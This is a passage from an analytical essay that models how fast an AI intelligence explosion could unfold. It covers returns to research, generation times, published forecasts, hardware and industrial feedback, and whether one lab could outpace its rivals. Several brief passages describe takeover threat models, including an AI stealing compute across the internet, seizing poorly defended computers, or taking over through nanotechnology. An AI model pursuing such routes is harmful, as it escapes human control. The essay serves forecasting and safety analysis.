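| 0.83 (chess) | 113% | Never |
| 1.07 (Tadepalli's central estimate) | 95% | 7 years |
| 1.39 (Chan and colleagues' example) | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.89 (language models) | 54% | 9 months |

With *λ* at 0.7 and *β* at 0.5, *r* is almost the same as in Chan and colleagues' example, but reaching the tenfold pace takes 31 months instead of 17.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes full automation from the first day, so the 17 months start only once AI does all the research. It also assumes that a fixed stock of chips doesn't slow the research. If experiment compute has the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill gave it, *λ* falls to 0.47 and each doubling takes 46% longer than the last.

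The third assumption is that *r* stays constant, which can't hold forever. Suppose that *λ* − *β* starts at 0.39 and falls by a tenth of that starting value with every doubling, because the best improvements run out. The pace of progress then peaks at about 4.4 times its starting level after 21 months and then falls. Measurements from the first few months would be almost the same as in the original case.

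The tenfold figure also refers to software alone. Today's AI progress comes from better software and more chips, and one study attributes 46% of the recent growth in time horizons to software. If that share holds for AI progress generally, freezing the stock of chips would immediately cut the overall pace by more than half. With the stock still frozen, a tenfold speedup in software progress would make overall progress 4.6 times as fast as it is today. In practice chips would probably keep arriving, so this is more a reason to be careful with the word "tenfold" than to expect slow progress.

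### The workforce on the first day

The calculation is too cautious in starting at roughly today's pace of progress, because a laboratory that automated all its research would suddenly have far more researchers.

Chan and colleagues estimate how many automated researchers an AI company could run. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which is one human working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

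The 20 million AI researchers are units of labour. They would produce much less than the same number of human experts with their own equipment, because they would share one stock of chips for experiments and many of them would have the same ideas. The estimate also assumes that an expert-level AI needs no more computation than today's models. If it needed 20 times as much for a day's work, the 20 million would shrink to 1 million. Finally, the estimate assumes that the researchers would use all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, which currently serves customers.

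If a company goes from 2,000 human researchers to 20 million AI ones, its research workforce grows 10,000-fold, but we can't use the growth formula to work out how much the extra labour is worth.

- With *λ* at 1.40, progress becomes about 400,000 times as fast, and software quality doubles in 30 seconds.
- With *λ* at 0.5, progress becomes 100 times as fast, and a doubling takes a day and a half.
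- With *λ* at 0.2, progress becomes six times as fast, and a doubling takes three weeks.

The 30-second figure is absurd because nobody could test an idea in that time. Researchers have checked the formula against workforces that grew by a few percent a year, so it is no guide to a 10,000-fold jump. The initial speed-up needs a separate estimate, which matters a great deal because a laboratory that starts eight times as fast goes through the 17-month sequence in about two months.

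### Why the length of a round matters

In the 17-month example, the growth formula predicts that software quality becomes infinite in month 19, which is impossible. This also affects the formula's predictions for the months before, because each doubling takes less time than the last. By the 20th, a doubling takes less than a day.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord traces this to the formula's assumption that improvement is continuous, as if every discovery immediately made all the AI researchers better. In reality, AIs find improvements, someone builds them into a new system, and only the new system does better research. Ord calls the time for one round the generation time.

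Each round adds a finite amount, so reaching infinity would take infinitely many rounds. Those rounds fit into a finite period only if they get shorter quickly enough. Rounds of 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to 2 years. Rounds of 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. If a round can never take less than some fixed time, progress can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the gain per round.

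Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, published the series 2 + 1 + ½ + … years in 1985, more than a decade before Yudkowsky used it. Each term is the time computers take to double in speed, so their speed would become infinite after four years. If nobody can bring out a new generation of computers in less than three months, the doublings instead take 24, 12, 6, 3, 3, 3, … months. Computers are then 32 times as fast after four years, and their speed grows 16-fold each year from then on, an extremely fast but constant rate.

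The right-hand column of the next table applies the same change to the 17-month example. It keeps *λ*, *β* and the starting pace, but the AI researchers get better only when a new system arrives, every three months. Software quality starts at 1.

| Months since full automation | Quality at today's steady pace | Improvements take effect at once | New system every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 13 | 5 |
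| 18 | 16 | 1,900 | 18 |
| 24 | 40 | Infinite since month 19 | 110 |
| 30 | 100 | | 2,000 |
| 36 | 260 | | 330,000 |

With three-month rounds, automation brings no visible benefit in the first year. By the end of the third year, software quality is more than a thousand times what today's pace would have produced. Every round still takes three months, but the gain per round rises from about 40% to 19-fold. It is unknown whether a single training run could deliver a 19-fold gain. If each round can at most double software quality, growth settles at 16-fold a year, as in Solomonoff's amended series.

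Ord thinks a minimum round length is likely. Some rounds are very short. An AI can rewrite the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools, known as a scaffold, within seconds. But a better scaffold around an unchanged model soon stops helping. Improving the main training run takes months per round, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. He therefore finds a sequence of phases plausible:

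1. Progress grows exponentially at the speed of human research.
2. Automation shortens the rounds, so the growth rate itself rises.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again but much faster.
4. Software approaches a ceiling and progress levels off.

His argument removes the infinity, which few people believed in, and weakens the case for the fastest scenarios. But the process could still be fast and dangerous. Even if automation made research only ten times as fast and the speed-up never grew, a laboratory would make a decade of progress every year.

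He also warns against reading too much into early data. Suppose a measure of AI ability grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and 30% in the third, and the pattern continues. The measure would be roughly 310 times its starting value after a year and would remain finite forever, even though a rising growth rate implies, under the usual economic formula, that growth is heading for infinity. So he wants companies to report their generation times as well as their growth rates, especially for the main training run and the training that follows it.

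### How far software could go

The number of doublings before software reaches its limits determines how large an explosion could be. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimate both the size and the length. Their model starts when AI can fully automate AI research and has three main inputs:

- The initial speed-up from automation is between 2-fold and 32-fold.
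- *r* is between 0.4 and 3.6.
- Software efficiency can improve by between 6 and 16 factors of ten before it reaches its limits.

They draw values from these ranges at random many times and record the results. Overall, they guess there is about a 60% chance that the explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten. A "year of progress" here means a year at recent rates from software and chips together, so software alone has to improve faster to make up for the lack of progress from chips.

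The ceiling on software progress is the least certain input. One author explained in a comment that, to estimate how far software could surpass the efficiency of the human brain, he asked various people about possible improvements and how large they guessed the gains would be, then had others review the results. He included some further fundamental improvements because a reviewer raised them and he didn't want to be biased towards a low figure. He called the estimates "especially speculative" and accepted that a much wider range would be fair, with more weight on very dramatic explosions. But a wider range should also extend downwards, because software progress could stall for reasons unrelated to the brain or to physics.

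Ord lists several such reasons. Even the best possible neural network may fall far short of what another kind of program could do on the same chips. The available data may lack much of what an AI would need to learn, particularly knowledge that people never write down. The first fully automated researchers may also pass on their weaknesses to their successors. He objects to the habit of assuming an explosion ends only at perfect intelligence, since the resulting AI could be well below that level.

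Six factors of ten are about 20 doublings, and 16 are about 53. If *r* stays high, the height of the ceiling makes little difference to how long it takes to get there. In the 17-month example with instant improvements, the 20th and 53rd doublings both fall in month 19. The ceiling matters much more with *r* at 1.07, because 20 doublings then take about five years and leave progress only 2.7 times as fast as at the start. If software reaches its ceiling at that point, progress never gets to ten times its starting speed.

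A millionfold gain in efficiency could mean running a million times as many copies of an AI without making it any more intelligent. Ord describes models of this kind as explosions of labour. He treats them as something of a lower bound, because the AIs could also choose to work on becoming more intelligent. He adds that abilities that are hard to check might still lag behind.

### What forecasters and AI researchers expect

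The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, emphasises "research taste" in its *AI Futures Model* (2025), whereas Davidson and Houlden's model focuses mainly on efficiency. Research taste is the ability to choose promising directions, select experiments and learn from the results. An AI with better taste gets more out of each experiment, which matters when chips are scarce. In the fastest simulated runs, improvements in taste alone are enough to make each doubling of AI capabilities take less time than the last. That happens if taste improves faster than useful experiments become harder to find.

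The simulations run from an "automated coder", which could replace a company's entire programming staff, to superintelligence. The group defines a superintelligence as an AI whose lead over the best humans is at least twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all mental tasks. Once AI surpasses the best human researchers, some runs reach superintelligence within months. In others, the rapid progress ends before then, and the AI needs more chips to get there.

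Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, reported the following probabilities in December 2025.

| From automated coder to superintelligence | The model with his inputs | His overall view |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |

The larger difference, 17 percentage points for the three-year figure, arises mainly because Lifland expects AI to speed up chip design, chip production and the economy in general, and the model leaves these effects out. The left-hand column is therefore closer to a forecast for software, although it still includes ordinary growth in the supply of chips. The starting point, when AI can do all of the coding, also differs from the ones used by Chan and colleagues and by Davidson and Houlden. People may still be choosing the experiments at that point, so part of the time goes into reaching full automation.

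In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project updated its model to simulate the leading company's training runs, because a software improvement helps only after someone has trained a model with it. The update thus accounts for Ord's generation time and, as his argument predicts, it produced a somewhat slower takeoff and a smaller chance of a very fast one. To allow for delays the model may have missed, Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, also set a six-month minimum in a quarter of his simulated runs for the step from automated coder to an AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. Other changes pointed towards a faster takeoff. For example, after seeing early results from a new test, Lifland raised his estimate of how fast research taste improves. The percentages from December are therefore only a rough guide to the group's present view.

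All of the updated forecasts assume that AI companies go as fast as the technology allows, so they would not be proved wrong if a government ordered a pause or a company stopped training after an accident. The forecasts also depend strongly on how the group builds its model. The December 2025 version put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous version did, more because the group had changed the model than because of new evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, wrote at the time that he trusted the model's estimate of takeoff speed less than its estimate of when takeoff would begin.

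People who build AI disagree at least as much. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but in 16 of the interviews researchers raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven researchers named compute as a possible limit and five named data. Fifteen distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI.

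Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One interviewee with experience inside the companies said that people there had watched earlier objections turn out to be false. Sceptics replied that companies that depend on investors have reasons to exaggerate. But views didn't divide exactly by employer. One scientist at a leading company thought people were wrong to picture an event that would suddenly start one day, when "it seems much more gradual".

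These interviews are better evidence of why participants held their views than of how common those views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found some of the 25 participants through personal recommendations, so the proportions may not hold for AI researchers in general. The interviews also took place before most of the automation of 2026. The definition that participants heard mentioned "exponential growth", which does not require each doubling to be faster than the last. A sceptic who rejected an explosion within a few weeks and one who expected no lasting acceleration could both count as doubting explosive growth.

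### Weeks, months or years

The calculations can be compared by how long they imply a millionfold gain in software quality would take. That gain is the lower end of Davidson and Houlden's range for the ceiling. The next table uses Chan and colleagues' values for *λ* and *β*, holds them constant and assumes that compute doesn't hold research back. The 20-fold jump in pace is towards the upper end of Davidson and Houlden's range.

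| Pace on the first day of full automation | New system every day | New system every three months |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 19 months | 39 months |
| 20 times today's | 5 weeks | 12 months |

If *r* is 1.07 and improvements take effect at once, the same gain takes five years starting from today's pace and three months starting from a pace 20 times as fast. If *r* is below 1, progress can still be fast for a while after a large initial jump, but it slows from the jump onward.

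Software progress would most plausibly take years to reach superintelligence if *r* is close to 1 and the initial jump is small, or if experiment compute is a serious limit. Lifland's figures give a 40% chance that getting from an automated coder to superintelligence takes more than three years or never finishes, even with help from hardware. The doubts researchers expressed in interviews also fit a timescale of years best.

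If "months" means years of progress within months, it fits more of the results than either alternative does. Chan and colleagues' example reaches that speed after more than a year of milder acceleration. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of at least three years' progress within one year at somewhat above 50%, and Lifland gives a 30% chance of superintelligence within a year, which would be a similar speed. Together, these results make an explosion on this scale a serious possibility, but they don't establish it as the likely outcome, because they share many inputs and most rely on the same weak estimates of *r*.

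No forecast discussed here has weeks as its central case. The five-week result in the table requires *r* to stay well above 1 for 20 doublings, automation to make research 20 times as fast all at once, and the laboratory to turn each day's discoveries into better AI researchers by the next morning. A company that still needs a three-month training run for most of its improvements can't do that, however high its returns to research. Hours or days, the range in Yudkowsky's definition of a hard takeoff, would require an even larger jump in research speed and even shorter rounds of improvement.

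## Adding chips, factories and robots

A software explosion needs no new chips, so who could start one depends on how much existing hardware it takes. If a few ordinary machines are enough, a small group could start one unnoticed, but if it takes the world's largest data centres, only a handful of companies and states could. More and better hardware could also keep progress going after software improvements stall.

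### The small project and the hardware overhang

Building the seed AI that Yudkowsky described in 1999 requires a good enough program at the start, and hardware becomes a problem only near the end. People later called this scenario the "brain in a box in a basement".

This works only if modest machines can run an AI well beyond human level. Salamon (2011), then at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), gave a reason to expect that they can. If software is what holds AI back, the computers available when someone writes the right program may be able to run it at far more than human speed. This surplus of computing power is called a hardware overhang.

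In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined what the overhang implies for speed. They started from an argument, made by several AI researchers and commentators, that processing power greater than the human brain's would become cheap within a few decades, that the software would probably follow within two decades of that, and that human-level AI would therefore arrive before 2060. Sandberg's blog post about their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), reports their conclusion that an early explosion, if one happens at all, is likely to be slower and more predictable than a late one.

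An invented example shows why it matters when the software is ready. Suppose the price of computation halves every two years, and running one human-level AI costs $1 billion a year when the hardware first becomes powerful enough. If the software is ready by then, a project with $1 billion a year can run one AI researcher, which adds almost nothing to a staff of thousands. The number of AI researchers then grows with computing power, on a trend outsiders can follow. If the software takes another 20 years, the price falls about 1,000-fold, so the same budget can run 1,000 AI researchers on the first day, and a group with $1 million a year can run one. When that day comes depends on an insight nobody can forecast.

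The small-project scenario needs the late case, in which hardware has been waiting for software.

### Modest machines and today's data centres

Developers found that bigger training runs produced better models in a fairly predictable way, and they bought chips to match, so they did not leave a large surplus of chips waiting. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, which is more than a hundredfold in four years. Before most of that growth had happened, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, and in 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened a training site in Memphis with 100,000 AI chips.

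Suppose a small project has a ten-thousandth of a leading company's training compute. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by about two thirds a year. At that rate, ordinary software progress would take more than eight years to let the project train a model as capable as today's leading ones. To get there sooner, the project would have to find its own ten-thousandfold improvement in efficiency, with very few chips for testing ideas.

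Nobody can rule that out. Davidson and Houlden guess that software could still improve at least a millionfold. But a large company that found or copied the same idea could apply it to ten thousand times as many chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's whole capacity could run 20 million AI researchers, so the small project could run 2,000. That is about as many researchers as a leading company employs, and it might be enough to keep improving for a while, but it would be enough to win only if nobody else learned of the idea.

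The AI could also try to steal computing power. Stolen machines scattered across the internet would be fairly useful for running extra copies of itself, but poorly suited to training a large model, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly over very fast connections.

There is still an overhang inside the largest companies. The chips a company uses to train a model can run an enormous number of copies of it as soon as training ends. If the model is the first that can do all AI research, the company gets a huge research workforce almost at once, much as in the late case of Shulman and Sandberg's argument.

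Today's computing needs therefore make an unnoticed project implausible, but they do much less to rule out an unnoticed breakthrough. Suppliers, power companies and anyone with satellite images can see a large data centre being built, but not which program it is running.

### Better chips and more of them

The fastest hardware loop is chip design. AI researchers design a chip that does more computation for the same money or electricity, a factory makes it, and a data centre installs it. The company can then run more AI researchers to work on the next design. Much of the design work is writing and simulating code, which suits AI.

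Even if AI reduced chip design time to nothing, manufacturing, testing and installation would still take most of a year unless they also got faster. Making an advanced chip takes months because it goes through hundreds of factory steps, and a mistake in the design can mean starting again. Chip performance has historically doubled about every two years, and there is no good estimate of how much AI could shorten that period.

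Once a better chip is available, it can spread quickly. If the total stock of computing power doubles every seven months, half of it is always less than seven months old, so new designs soon supply most of it. If the stock doubled only every two years, as fast as chips improve, new chips would take two years to supply half of the total.

The next loop, making more chips, is slower because it needs new buildings and machines. AI services earn money, the money pays for more chip factories, and the additional chips run more AI. A chip factory takes years to build. It needs machines that print circuits on silicon, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines used for the most advanced chips. AI could help get more working chips out of existing factories, which could have much effect within months. It could also help plan construction or find a simpler way to make the machines,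 but those would take longer to matter.

The seven-month doubling may overstate how fast this loop runs, because part of that growth came from factories that switched to AI chips from other products. Such switching has a limit. Suppose AI uses 10% of the world's advanced chip-making capacity. Taking over the other 90% allows a tenfold increase, which lasts about 23 months at a doubling every seven months. After that, growth depends on better designs and new factories.

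Electricity sets a similar limit. If the computation chips do per unit of electricity doubles every two years, while total computing power doubles every seven months, then AI's demand for electricity doubles about every ten months. Demand would be nearly 30 times as high after four years, and power plants and grid connections often take that long to build.

### An industrial base that builds itself

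Chip factories, power plants and machine tools all come from the wider economy, so in the slowest and largest loop, AI expands industry as a whole. Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, has done the most work on this possibility. Its 2025 essay *The industrial explosion* divides the expansion into three stages.

At first, people still do the physical work, but AI tells them what to do. An AI might guide an inexperienced worker through a repair, or redesign a production line while it is running. The essay argues that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. By comparison, a tenfold rise would take 116 years if output per worker grew by 2% a year. Some of the increase could come from people who move into physical work after AI takes over their office jobs. No factory has yet shown anything close to a tenfold gain from AI instructions.

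Next, robots replace the human workers, and AI-run factories build more robots and factories. The essay estimates that, with today's physical technology, such an industrial base could reproduce itself about once a year.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reached a similar figure from data on US industry. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the mental work people do.) He used input-output tables, which list how much steel, electricity, machinery and so on each industry buys from the others, to estimate how long the industries would need to produce a second copy of themselves if labour cost nothing. He explains the method in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*. He estimates that it would take roughly one year, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

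How quickly the industrial base doubles depends heavily on how much the industries reinvest and how long construction takes. The table shows doubling times if factories and machines worth $100 billion produce $80 billion of new goods a year, after deducting the cost of materials and wear.

| Share of output that goes into new factories | No construction delay | One year to build a factory | Two years |
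|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 months | 17 months | 22 months |
| Half | 21 months | 28 months | 34 months |

Annual doubling is therefore plausible only for an economy that devotes most of its output to growth and builds quickly. Binder suggests that such an economy would prefer cheap, disposable infrastructure. If industry doubles every year, five-year-old machines make up only a few percent of the total, so there is little reason to build them to last 30 years. He also thinks that scarce raw materials would not be a hard limit.

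Robots are a long way from this today. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, robot production doubles about every three years on average, and it can't grow much faster until new factories open. The main shortage is in high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. Their supply limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, about 30 times the current level. Reaching that limit would take about five doublings, which is 15 years at the average rate or five years if production doubles annually. Epoch AI expects the supply of reducers to grow as suppliers respond to demand, so it is probably less of an obstacle than the time needed to build the factories.

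Davidson and MacAskill argue in *When will AI transform the physical world?* that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger in industry than in software. One reason to agree is that, as Trammell points out, duplicate factories add output while duplicate research adds almost nothing. Industry can therefore keep doubling without new ideas as long as it has space, energy and materials. This supports the idea that self-improvement in industry can continue, but not that it would be fast.

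The last stage is nanotechnology, which Yudkowsky also expected a seed AI to use. Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for doubling times as short as a week. Some bacteria double in under half an hour, so fast replication is physically possible. But no bacterium can make a computer chip, and nobody has built a general-purpose machine that assembles things atom by atom. To take over within days through hardware, an AI would have to design such a machine and get it to work with hardly any experiments, in other people's laboratories, which is the least supported step in the strong form of the claim.

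### When software and hardware research speed each other up

The estimates of *r* concern whether software research can accelerate on its own. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens if AI also does hardware research and works in the rest of the economy. Better software then makes each chip more productive, better chips run more AI researchers, and those researchers improve both software and chips. The economy adds a second feedback loop, because higher output pays for more chips and research.

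Two fields can therefore accelerate together even if neither could alone. Suppose AI does all the research on software and chips, spending on chips is constant, and AI labour equals software quality times chip performance. Let *r* be 0.7 for software and 0.6 for hardware.

- If only software improves, each doubling of accumulated research adds 0.7 doublings to the AI workforce, and the next doubling of research takes 23% longer.
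- If only hardware improves, it adds 0.6 doublings, and the next takes 32% longer.
- If both improve, it adds 1.3 doublings, and the next takes 19% less time.

In this simplified version, with the economic feedback left out, the condition for acceleration is

(automated share of software research × *r* for software) + (automated share of hardware research × *r* for hardware) > 1

Hardware can contribute a lot even if AI does only a small part of the research, because chips have historically shown much weaker diminishing returns than other fields. If *r* for hardware were 3, automating a fifth of hardware research would add the same 0.6 as in the example. Davidson and colleagues find that automating a task in hardware research contributes several times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in producing ordinary goods.

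Ho and Whitfill's lower, more pessimistic estimate for language model software, 0.63, assumes a fixed stock of chips. If the stock grew as fast as the AI workforce, their original estimate of 1.89 would apply again. The loop-strength estimate by Cunningham and colleagues also leaves out growth in chips, and they list hardware and data among the extensions still to be made.

When Davidson and colleagues included the whole economy in their model, they found that growth becomes explosive once AI does 13% of the tasks in every sector. At 8%, long-run growth in output only doubles. In an illustrative simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere, output becomes infinite within six years. If the feedback is only just above the threshold, output may take many decades to become infinite.

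Anthropic's report that AI led 26% of its research in August 2026 does not mean the world has passed the 13% threshold. That threshold is full automation of 13% of tasks in every sector, including factories and chip plants, while Anthropic's figure counts research that a human still supervises.

The threshold also depends on an assumption that Davidson and colleagues themselves consider unrealistic, namely that enough AI labour can make up for slow progress on the tasks only people can do. Under Tadepalli's baseline of 0.61 for how well tasks substitute for one another, even unlimited AI labour raises research output by at most 43% if AI can do 13% of research tasks, and by at most 14% if it can do 5%. The feedback through hardware would soon fade unless AI kept taking over new tasks.

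Economists who emphasise this limit expect far less. In a preliminary draft of *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti fitted a model to the history of automation. In their model, growth accelerates over the next 75 years, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060.

Davidson and colleagues reply that explosive growth remains possible if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough, so the disagreement is largely about the pace of automation. A model fitted to past automation may be a poor guide to machines that can learn almost any mental task. Physical tasks are different because somebody has to build a robot for each job, and robot production is growing slowly. The 13% figure is best taken as evidence that feedback between sectors matters, and the six-year figure as evidence that it could matter soon if automation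 spreads very widely.

As in the software models, growth in the simulation becomes infinite only if the time each round of feedback takes shrinks towards zero, an assumption Ord questions in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. A round that includes building a factory takes years at first, and that time can't get close to zero without some entirely new way of manufacturing. The sum of returns may well exceed 1 while each round is still slow.

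### What a lone project gives up by relying on hardware

Hardware makes fast progress more likely to last. If software reaches its ceiling, or *r* for software is slightly below 1, more and better chips can keep AI improving. Suppose a company's software improves a millionfold in 19 months and then stops. If its computing power then doubles every year, it gains another thousandfold in ten years, which is still a large gain but far slower than in the first 19 months.

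Relying on hardware also makes the process depend on more than one company. A company can keep a new algorithm secret and install it overnight, but it can't build a chip industry in secret or alone. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the most advanced chips and depends on ASML's machines, and data centres need power, land and permits. Any of these firms, or the governments with authority over them, could refuse to supply the leader or could supply its rivals too.

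The benefits also spread to other companies. If an AI designs a better chip and TSMC makes it, TSMC learns from the work and may use what it learned for other customers. Burtsev extended his model of the feedback to several organisations and found that shared improvements can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single organisation is. In that case, progress accelerates everywhere without a single runaway company.

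Another country may even take the lead, because the country with the best AI may not be the one that can build factories fastest. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether authoritarian governments, which may have a structural advantage in expanding industry, could lose the race to build AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance.

For the fifth row of the worksheet, new hardware can probably arrive soon enough to extend an explosion that takes several years, and it might sustain one that software alone could not. In an explosion that takes weeks, hardware can't add much beyond the chips the leader already has. If a company's software stalls after a year and it then needs two more years to build new chip factories, everyone else has those two years to respond.

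## Comparing the leader with its rivals

Whether one company pulls away from its rivals depends on how far ahead it is and how much it can improve before the next company reaches its present level. Fast progress does not by itself leave one company alone at the top. If five companies each make ten years of progress in one year, they may finish in the order they started.

### A takeoff shorter than the lag

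*Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014) summarises the chapter of Bostrom's book that addresses this question. Bostrom compared the leading project's head start with the time an AI would take to go from human level to superintelligence. In the historical races he looked at, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If the rise to superintelligence takes weeks, rivals who are months behind will not have started their own when the leader finishes. If it takes decades, many projects will be partway through it at the same time.

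The hard case is in between, where the rise and the lag both last months. Bostrom thought a single winner was possible here too. A second project could start to take off before the first had finished and still be far behind when the first reached superintelligence, because progress is fastest at the end.

Grace argued that early leads are less secure than they look. Until an AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar speed. A project can pull ahead of its rivals by its own efforts only once its AI does most of that work.

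The hard case is the most relevant one because the estimates of software progress allow for an explosion that takes a year or two, and rivals today are months behind the leader.

### Two projects three months apart

Take the software explosion that becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. If *t* is the number of months since full automation and software quality starts at 1, the leader's quality is approximately

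A(t) = (1 − t/19)^(−2.56)

A follower takes exactly the same path three months later. The leader's advantage is then

A(t) ÷ A(t − 3) = ((22 − t) ÷ (19 − t))^2.56

At month 15, for example, this is (7 ÷ 4)^2.56, or about 4.2.

| Month | Leader's software quality | Follower's software quality | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.5-fold |
| 10 | 6.8 | 3.2 | 2-fold |
| 15 | 54 | 13 | 4-fold |
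| 17 | 320 | 30 | 10-fold |
| 18 | 1,900 | 54 | 35-fold |

The follower stays three months behind, but its position gets worse because the leader improves more and more in each three-month period. If quality instead kept doubling every 4.5 months, the leader's advantage would stay at 1.6-fold. If *r* were 0.83, as in computer chess, the advantage from the same lag would fall from about 1.7-fold to 1.2-fold in under six years.

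For most of the period the two projects look evenly matched. A government that checked on them at month 10 would find the leader twice as good as its rival, not much more than the gap at the start. By month 18, the leader could run 35 times as many AI researchers as its rival, with the same ability and on the same number of chips.

If software can't improve more than a millionfold, the leader reaches that limit just before month 19, when it is almost 10,000 times ahead. The follower reaches it just before month 22, and the two are then level. The leader has at least a hundredfold advantage for about three months, so it has to use its lead in that time.

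These figures rest on the assumption that every improvement takes effect at once, which Ord doubts. If each project can release a new system only every three months, the follower is always one system behind, so the leader's advantage is whatever one new system adds. In the earlier calculation with three-month rounds, that advantage was 1.4-fold at the start and 19-fold after three years. If no new system can more than double software quality, a rival three months behind never faces more than a twofold disadvantage. Long training runs therefore limit how far followers fall behind, as well as slowing the explosion.

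The example also assumes that neither project learns anything from the other or from anyone else. Much of the disagreement about whether one AI could dominate alone is about this assumption.

### Hanson's case for shared progress

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson listed factors that determine how far the best competitor in a field beats the others. He said the winner's margin grows if competitors start with very different resources, if earlier wins make later ones easier, or if quality depends on a few big design choices. It shrinks if competitors can find out what the others are doing, use the same standards, or buy their inputs from one another.

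Hanson thought history was moving towards smaller margins between leaders and their rivals. The form of life that all present organisms share seems to have eliminated every competitor. Farming and industry spread much more evenly, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

Yudkowsky agreed with the factors on the list and added some of his own. One was how much the competitors' designs differ, since it is hard to copy from a rival whose system works on different principles. Another was whether competitors can share what they gain. Any number of firms can use a good design, but an AI that takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet could then keep other AIs off them.

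How far a leader could get ahead of its rivals depends partly on how many discoveries separate today's AI from a superhuman one. Yudkowsky guessed about ten, with perhaps only one or two important ones, while Hanson expected a few large insights and a great many small ones. If superhuman AI requires 1,000 small improvements, a company that finds 50 of them still depends on other people for the remaining 950, and its rivals are in a similar position. But one laboratory might find all the discoveries itself and keep them secret if only three large insights are needed.

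The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a related argument in a contribution to Grace's summary. A small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless its technology is enormously better. The group also has a reason to sell or license its technology, which is worth more when more people use it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else.

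That number depends on the size of the team. By the same arithmetic, a company that spends $100 billion would need to become only 100 times as productive. Growth in AI budgets has therefore weakened the argument when applied to the largest companies, though the argument remains strong when applied to a small team.

### What deep learning did to the two forecasts

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay published after GPT-4's release, checks predictions the two men made between 2008 and 2013 against the progress of deep learning (the training of large neural networks). Three of the predictions concern whether one project could get far ahead of its rivals.

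The first disagreement was about how hard it would be to pass knowledge from one AI to another. Yudkowsky expected this to be very hard, even between AIs with the same design, because each would form its own concepts. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they do in most young technologies, and sharing to become easier. Designs did converge, as most of the field moved to neural networks and largely to the transformer. Developers now routinely reuse what one network has learned in another, for instance by adapting a language model to handle images. The essay sides with Hanson on this point.

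Hanson also won the second point, which was about improvements in method. Yudkowsky thought an improvement to one AI would seldom help another project. In practice, a better transformer helps with language, speech and images at any company that learns of it.

The third was about computing power. Yudkowsky expected algorithms to matter far more than hardware, and guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe 1996, could run a mind about as clever as a human's. Hanson put more weight on hardware. From 2012 to 2020, the compute used in leading training runs doubled about every six months, and most of the advances relied on that growth.

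Yudkowsky did better on other questions. He dismissed Cyc, a project to write down common knowledge by hand as millions of logical statements, while Hanson had thought it promising. He was also more right than Hanson about whether AI would arrive before computer simulations of human brains. The essay concludes that Hanson did a little better overall.

Some readers disagreed. One objected that two finished language models can exchange knowledge only if one is trained on the other's output, and that developers mostly train new models from scratch. Another thought Yudkowsky had clearly been more accurate than Hanson about how soon capable AI would arrive and how general its design would be, but that Hanson had been more accurate about compute, large investments and projects that sell their output to the world.

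Hanson's successful predictions are mixed evidence on whether a single AI could come to dominate alone. Shared designs make it easier for a follower to use a discovery once it leaks, but the importance of compute has reduced the number of serious competitors, because few organisations can afford the chips. All of these predictions concern the years before AI did much AI research, so they are reasonable evidence about how ideas have spread so far, but much weaker evidence about a company that has automated its research and stopped publishing.

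### Whether a slow takeoff could still have one winner

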